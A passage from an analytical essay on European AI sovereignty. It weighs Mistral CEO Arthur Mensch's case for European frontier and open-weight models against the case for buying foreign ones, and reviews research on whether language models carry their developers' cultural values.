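Mensch's remedies mainly address economic power. He defines sovereignty by leverage, meaning what one side can withhold or charge for in a dispute. He told the deputies that Europe would have no leverage over the United States if it imported all its digital services, but would have something to bargain with if it made some of them and exported a few.

Open-weight models are the remedy he has worked on longest. He described them to the deputies as a way to decentralise the market and displace established companies. He also wants European companies to own the data centres that turn Europe's electricity into tokens, and he asks governments to issue permits for these centres faster and reserve electricity for them.

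His other main request is that governments direct more public spending to European AI, so that suppliers can borrow against future orders. Public spending makes up nearly half of Europe's GDP, he said. Public bodies already provide about 20% of Mistral's software revenue. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's head of public affairs, asked for a European preference in public contracts and for a definition of "sovereign" cloud that excludes companies under foreign control. Mensch added that what matters is where a supplier reinvests its profits in research. These rules would favour Mistral over the European subsidiaries of American companies. Yet he told the same hearing that regulation does not work as a defence, because large companies can best afford to comply.

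On 15 October 2026 Mensch made the wider case in a LinkedIn essay, "Build or surrender". *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called leaving frontier models to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake". He argued that Europe had done the same with the internet by building applications on other people's platforms, and that the €260 billion a year is the result. He thinks AI will be worse because, as *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises his reasoning, the internet runs on open protocols that nobody owns, but the owner of a model can raise the price, restrict what customers do with it or withdraw a version. Five days after the essay, Mensch said that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models.

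European companies get software for the €260 billion they spend, so the figure doesn't measure how much they lose by buying from abroad. A European supplier might have charged more or delivered something worse. Mensch's point about ownership is stronger, because it holds even when the imported product is good value.

### The case for using other people's models

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued in her State of the Union address in September that Europe can gain a great deal from AI without developing the most advanced technology. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal-software company Legora, considers a competitive European frontier lab wishful thinking. He sees models as a raw material and applications as Europe's opportunity. Legora runs entirely on models it buys and was raising money at a valuation of $8.5 billion, according to Huxiu. Only 20%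 of EU companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, and only 5.2% did in Romania. Most companies could therefore gain more by starting to use today's models than by waiting for a better European one.

Jo Caudron, a Belgian writer on technology, goes further in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*. He argues that Europe needs the most useful models rather than the most powerful, and that no superpower could use AI as a weapon of domination without bringing down the world order it depends on.

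Whether Junestrand is right depends on how similar models become. If several suppliers offer similar models, Legora can switch between them and keep most of the profit. If the best models stay well ahead, their owners can charge Legora more or compete with it. Mensch warned of this danger in July, according to Stan. Junestrand conceded part of this when someone asked whether getting new American models later than US companies do is a competitive disadvantage, and he replied that of course it is.

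Europe might also have to give up a lot for early access. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to proposals that Europe offer American companies energy and permitting incentives in return for frontier models. She thinks supporters of these proposals would concede almost anything.

A middle position is for Europe to keep its own model as a backup. Huxiu compares this to Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe built even though the American GPS was free. Until 2000, the US military deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and Europe couldn't prevent it. A backup improves Europe's bargaining position even if Mistral never overtakes its competitors, which fits Mensch's idea of leverage.

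But a spare model is only useful to customers who can switch to it. Cornelißen points out that for a company in Cologne, a model from Paris is as foreign as one from San Francisco, though Paris offers a better legal framework. He advises companies to write software that works with several models and to choose a replacement in advance. He also notes that when Mistral announced Large 4 as an open-weight model, it had published neither the weights nor a licence, so customers had to wait for Mistral to release them.

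### Mistral's own dependence

Mistral sells or would profit from each remedy on Mensch's list. Cornelißen sensibly applies the same caution to the other camp, since Legora's business depends on models it buys.

Mistral's own dependence on the United States is a harder difficulty. Nolan notes that the company relies on American technology for chips and cloud computing and has recently expanded a partnership with Microsoft. American venture-capital funds also own part of Mistral. Mensch told the deputies that they hold less than 30% and that some of the return on their investment will go back to the United States. Mistral has a very small stake in Campus IA, a huge data-centre project near Paris. A deputy said at the hearing that an Abu Dhabi fund has put €35 billion into the project, and Mensch acknowledged that part of the site will serve the big cloud companies.

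Mensch doesn't deny any of this. At the start of the hearing, he asked whether Europe could compete without depending on outsiders and answered "obviously not". He said he would have been delighted to have European investors, but there weren't any, and Mistral could have built nothing without foreign capital. He calls sovereignty a path that Europe starts from its present weakness, taking over more of the work as its companies grow. He also said that Mistral turns down approaches from American companies seeking to buy it and intends to stay independent.

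This is a reasonable answer on chips, at least for a few years. If Washington stopped exporting them, Mistral could not expand, but the chips it already owns would keep working, whereas access to a hosted model can be cut off the same day. The answer is less convincing on leverage. Mensch told the deputies that Mistral makes 25% of its revenue outside Europe, while Nolan reported 40% in August. On Mistral's revenue target of €1 billion, that would be €250 million to €400 million, less than 0.2% of what Europe pays American suppliers. For now, Europe has far more leverage through ASML, the Dutch company whose machines advanced chipmakers depend on.

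Chinese open-weight models further complicate his position because they already give customers an alternative to American suppliers and keep prices down, as he wants open models to do. Ecosia cut its costs by switching from Mistral to these models. Mensch replied in his essay that "dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence". A company that only downloads models has no influence over which models are released next, when, or under what licence.

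He is right about that, and some recent Chinese models, such as Kimi K3, come with licence conditions that their makers can tighten in the next version. But this dependence is milder than relying on a hosted service. Neither Beijing nor the developer can switch off a copy already running in Germany, and European engineers can inspect it and train it further. If new releases stopped, Ecosia would still have a working model, but it would slowly become outdated and Ecosia would need another developer to make the next one.

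## Cultural homogenization, and multilingual and local models as a remedy

The Chinese models that Ecosia runs on its European servers carry whatever outlook their developers gave them. According to the Assemblée nationale record, Mensch told the inquiry in May 2026 that AI shapes cultural representations, language and ethics because it produces content. Models have "a certain politics", he said, and they come between people and the information they read or the actions they take. Without models of its own, Europe would have to import them and would depend on choices made elsewhere, above all in the United States and China, and on the resulting biases.

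He had made a narrower claim to the *New York Times* in April 2024, in a profile which DT Next reprinted as *Europe’s AI ‘champion’ eyes tech giants in US*. He called the threat from American AI giants to other cultures more imminent than AGI, and said that French and American values "differ in subtle but important ways". By 2026 he had added China, but he gave the worry less weight. It came last among the problems he listed to the deputies, after the trade deficit and security of supply, and he said it did not directly concern Mistral.

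### How a model acquires an outlook

Developers usually start training a language model by having it predict the next token in its training text, much of which is English. The model learns facts, phrases and associations roughly in proportion to how often they occur. If the text mentions Thanksgiving far more often than Danish midsummer bonfires, the model will be able to give more information about Thanksgiving, even when it writes in Danish.

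In the second stage, people or other models rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts it to give more answers like those that score well. This sets its tone, what it refuses to discuss and how it judges. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, point out that the big American companies typically use American crowd workers as raters. Hiring raters elsewhere may not change much. According to USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, companies do employ people from various countries but train them to apply standardised Western criteria.

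Mensch told the deputies that Mistral now relies less on human raters. Since 2023 or 2024 it has mostly used software environments that run the code a model writes to test whether it works, and its remaining annotators have doctorates. This makes sense for a company that sells coding agents. But software cannot check whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so people still have to decide what makes a good one.

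### Ignorance, foreign values and convergence

Cultural homogenization can happen in several ways. A model may lack information about a culture, or describe it accurately but apply another culture's values. Its users may also come to write and think alike, even if they all shared the model's values from the start.

The USC article summarises an opinion paper by Yalda Daryani and colleagues, who reviewed existing studies. They report that models often answer questions in other languages with American or European examples, such as US holidays and English-language films, and describe non-Western traditions in less detail or as stereotypes. This lack of knowledge is probably the easiest problem to fix, because developers can train models on more text from the neglected cultures.

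Values are harder to change. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of five GPT models with international values surveys, in which all five models' values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. That group includes Scandinavia, so the models' values are not purely American, and some Europeans already share them.

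Rystrøm and colleagues tested whether models that are better at a language also better reflect the values of its speakers. They used three Gemma models from Google and three models from OpenAI, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. Models tend to agree with whatever a direct question suggests, so the researchers instead asked each one to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and write their replies. The language of the request was the only clue to nationality. They then compared the share of imagined people in favour with the real share in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

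Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched local values more closely in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this was true only in English. The relationship was not significant in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched local opinion less well. The best match was a correlation of about 0.4, where 1 means that the model ranks topics by popularity exactly as the population does. When writing in Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American opinion than to Dutch opinion. Three showed the same bias in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

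So models that are fluent in a language don't reliably express local values, at least in the case of these models, which are all more than two years old. The researchers also tried early Mistral models and Meta's Llama models, but dropped them because they either didn't follow the instructions consistently or answered in English whatever the language of the question.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on convergence. In it, 118 people in India and the United States wrote about topics from their own cultures, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles, changing what they wrote as well as how they wrote it. The suggestions also saved the Americans more effort than the Indians. This is direct evidence of homogenization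 while people are using the tool, but it does not show that the Indian participants kept the new style afterwards or thought differently.

Daryani and colleagues fear the effect will build up, because text that people write with AI becomes training data for later models. That is plausible, but their review does not measure how fast it happens.

### Mistral's models in values tests

If a model takes on its developer's culture, Mistral's models should suit Europeans better than American models do. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) provides the most useful test of this. It compares ten models' answers to questions from the European Social Survey with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The questions cover topics such as trust, climate change, gender equality and personal values.

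For each question, they took the distance between the model's answer and a person's, divided it by the number of points on the scale, and subtracted the result from one. If a person chooses 2 on a five-point scale and the model chooses 4, the score is 0.6. The table gives the average score for seven of the models on the 45 questions that all ten answered. It also gives the standard deviation of the country averages, which is larger when a model matches people's answers much better in some countries than in others.

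| Model | Developer's country | Average agreement | Spread between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | United States | 0.745 | 0.021 |
| Mistral Large | France | 0.708 | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 0.703 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek V4 | China | 0.608 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 0.591 | 0.025 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | France | 0.584 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 0.581 | 0.025 |

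Mistral's two models have very different scores, and Medium 3.5 scores almost the same as GPT-5.5, so the developer's country doesn't predict the score well. The averages deserve little weight, because Wightman and colleagues warn that they change with the choice of questions and with variation in the models' answers. Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.7 also tend to pick the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

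Differences between groups of people were more stable. Averaged across the models, agreement was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, with a gap of 0.09. It was also higher among richer and better-educated people, and lower among religious people, especially Muslims. The gaps between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for the make-up of their populations. Bulgarians therefore have more reason than Swedes to object to the models' values, and switching to Mistral Medium 3.5 would not help them much, since its results vary between countries slightly more than those of the GPT models.

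The researchers asked everything in English, so their results may not show how Mistral's models behave in French. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers in English, Spanish and French on the Political Compass, a questionnaire with an economic scale from left (−10) to right (10) and a social scale from libertarian (−10) to authoritarian (10). Mistral Large scored −4.9 on the economic scale and −5.3 on the social scale in English, and −6.2 and −7.4 in French. Its scores shifted by up to about two points between languages, but it stayed left-wing and libertarian in all three, as did GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. No single position could represent French voters in any case, because their views vary widely on both scales.

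*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) gives Mensch more support. The researchers asked a range of models to describe politically prominent people in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral judgements in the descriptions differed between models from different parts of the world, and the same model's judgements differed between languages. Origin may matter more when a model describes a controversial politician than when it answers a general question about values. But the researchers also found clear differences among American models and among Chinese ones, so countries that import American AI are not getting a single American outlook.

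### Saba, a local model that lasted seven months

In February 2025, Mistral AI introduced Saba, a language model built for particular regions (*Mistral Saba*, 2025). It was designed for Arabic and many languages of Indian origin, with particular strength in southern ones such as Tamil. The company argued that large general-purpose models may be proficient in several languages but lack linguistic nuance, cultural background and detailed regional knowledge. Saba had 24 billion parameters and could run on a single graphics processor. Mistral AI describes it as a version of its general Small model, trained further on "meticulously curated datasets" from the Middle East and South Asia, but does not list the datasets.

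The company claimed that Saba gave more accurate and relevant answers than models over five times its size. Data Phoenix reported that it beat Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small 3 on Arabic benchmarks. The comparison with Small 3 is the most informative because the two models are about the same size, which suggests that the regional training text explains Saba's higher scores. However, these are the developer's own results, and such benchmarks mostly test knowledge and comprehension. They are evidence that local training reduces gaps in a model's knowledge, but they don't show whether Saba's judgements suited readers in Cairo or Chennai.

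Mistral retired Saba on 30 September 2025 and refers Saba users to Mistral Small 4, a general-purpose model from March 2026. Mistral AI's model description, *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*, lists support for dozens of languages and names eleven, including Arabic but no South Asian language. Mistral AI's *Changelog* lists no other regional language model up to late October 2026, but many models for coding, speech and reading documents. Mistral AI advertises its Mistral 3 family, from December 2025, as covering more than 40 languages, and presents Large 4 simply as a general-purpose model.

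Mistral has therefore moved from local models to multilingual ones. This makes commercial sense because specialised models are expensive to keep up to date, and each new general model can overtake them. The newer models may also answer questions about the Arab world better than Saba did. But the move fits poorly with the argument Mistral used to sell Saba, that general models miss what matters locally.

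Saba's retirement also shows a weakness of commercial local models. Mistral hosted Saba or installed it on clients' premises but did not offer a public download, so anyone who used the hosted version had no copy to keep. Apertus, a Swiss model, avoids this problem because anyone can download it, study how the developers built it and adapt it. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, and about 40% of its training data is in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh. However, it was well behind the best commercial models when it came out, and a local model can do little for a culture if most people prefer ChatGPT.

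### A levy for European culture

In March 2026, Mensch warned in *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe* that AI was putting the continent's "diverse and multilingual heritage" at risk. He called for a levy on the revenue of every commercial provider of AI models in Europe, including foreign ones, so the remedy doesn't depend on anyone choosing a European model. The money would go to a central fund for new content and the cultural sectors, according to Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026). In return, providers would be protected from lawsuits for training on material accessible on the web.

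Herblin-Stoop suggested a rate of 1% to 1.5% on Mistral's behalf, according to an AFP report in Columbia Gorge News. Torregano (2026) puts the rate at 3% to 5% in *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture*, and adds that the French music-rights society Sacem cautiously welcomed the idea while producers preferred voluntary licences.

At the lower rate, Mistral would pay roughly €7.5 million to €11 million a year if it reaches its target of €1 billion in revenue and makes three quarters of that in Europe. That is far less than the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay to settle a single class action by authors. Mistral has its own reasons to want protection, because the French news site Mediapart accused it in February 2026 of training on copyrighted books, including *Harry Potter* and *The Little Prince*. The company replied that it respects authors' opt-outs, but that popular works are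 hard to exclude completely because they appear in so many places online.

The levy could help European writers and film-makers, but it would not require any developer to train on their work or change how it rates a model's answers. The legal protection might change the models more. In 2024 Mistral was training on large amounts of out-of-copyright 19th-century French literature, and safer access to recent works would give its models a more up-to-date picture of Europe.

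In a policy white paper, Mistral AI also asks the EU to build a multilingual archive of public-domain works for training. This would help models learn about Europe's past, but a model that learned about France from Balzac and Zola would also learn the values of their time. The archive would also include translated speeches from European institutions, along with the originals. These are more recent but hardly typical of how Europeans talk.

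### "As little bias as possible"

During the May hearing, the deputy Arnaud Saint-Martin asked what politics guided Mistral's own models. Mensch replied that how a model should answer a loaded question is, in a way, an editorial matter. He said Mistral's strategy is to follow instructions and have as little bias as possible, though he did not claim it had completely solved the problem. He added that the editorial question really arises with chatbots for the general public, which are "not really our subject".

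This is hard to reconcile with his statement that models have a politics. Developers can only reduce bias relative to some standard, and Mensch did not name one. A model at the middle of every scale would be no more French than American, while a Pole could reasonably call a model that matches French opinion biased.

The two statements fit together better if he means that every model has default views, and that Mistral tries to keep them weak so that customers can set their own. That would be a sensible design for a company with clients in many countries. But it also weakens the cultural case for buying from Mistral, since a ministry can give instructions to an American model too. The remaining argument is that open weights give customers control, but that is true wherever the developer is based.

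In September and October 2026, Mistral added two models from the Chinese developer Z.ai to its platform, the second a week after Mensch published "Build or surrender". European customers can now get Chinese models through a French supplier, which may make their access more secure. But the models still reflect the choices and biases of a foreign developer, which Mensch had warned the deputies about.

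Mensch also sets consumer chatbots aside too quickly. Mistral has had one, Le Chat, since February 2024, and made it part of a new assistant called Vibe two weeks after the hearing. Its business customers matter more, because banks, employers and public offices write much of what people read. If they draft it with Mistral's models, those models will influence everyday French. Mistral even recommended Saba for producing educational material when it announced the model. So Mistral may have more cultural influence than Mensch suggested, and more reason to explain its editorial choices.

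That influence would grow if Mistral succeeded. Mensch told the deputies that Europe's linguistic and cultural diversity is one of its few advantages in AI, but a single dominant supplier could reduce it. People in Lisbon, Helsinki and Sofia would get suggestions from the same few models and, judging by the Indian writers' experience, would write more alike. If the supplier were French instead of American, their writing would still converge, but in a different direction. Diversity would be safer if many local teams adapted open models for their own languages, as Mistral's licences often allow. But someone has to pay for that work, and Mistral does its own custom training for what it calls strategic customers, which leaves out most small language communities.
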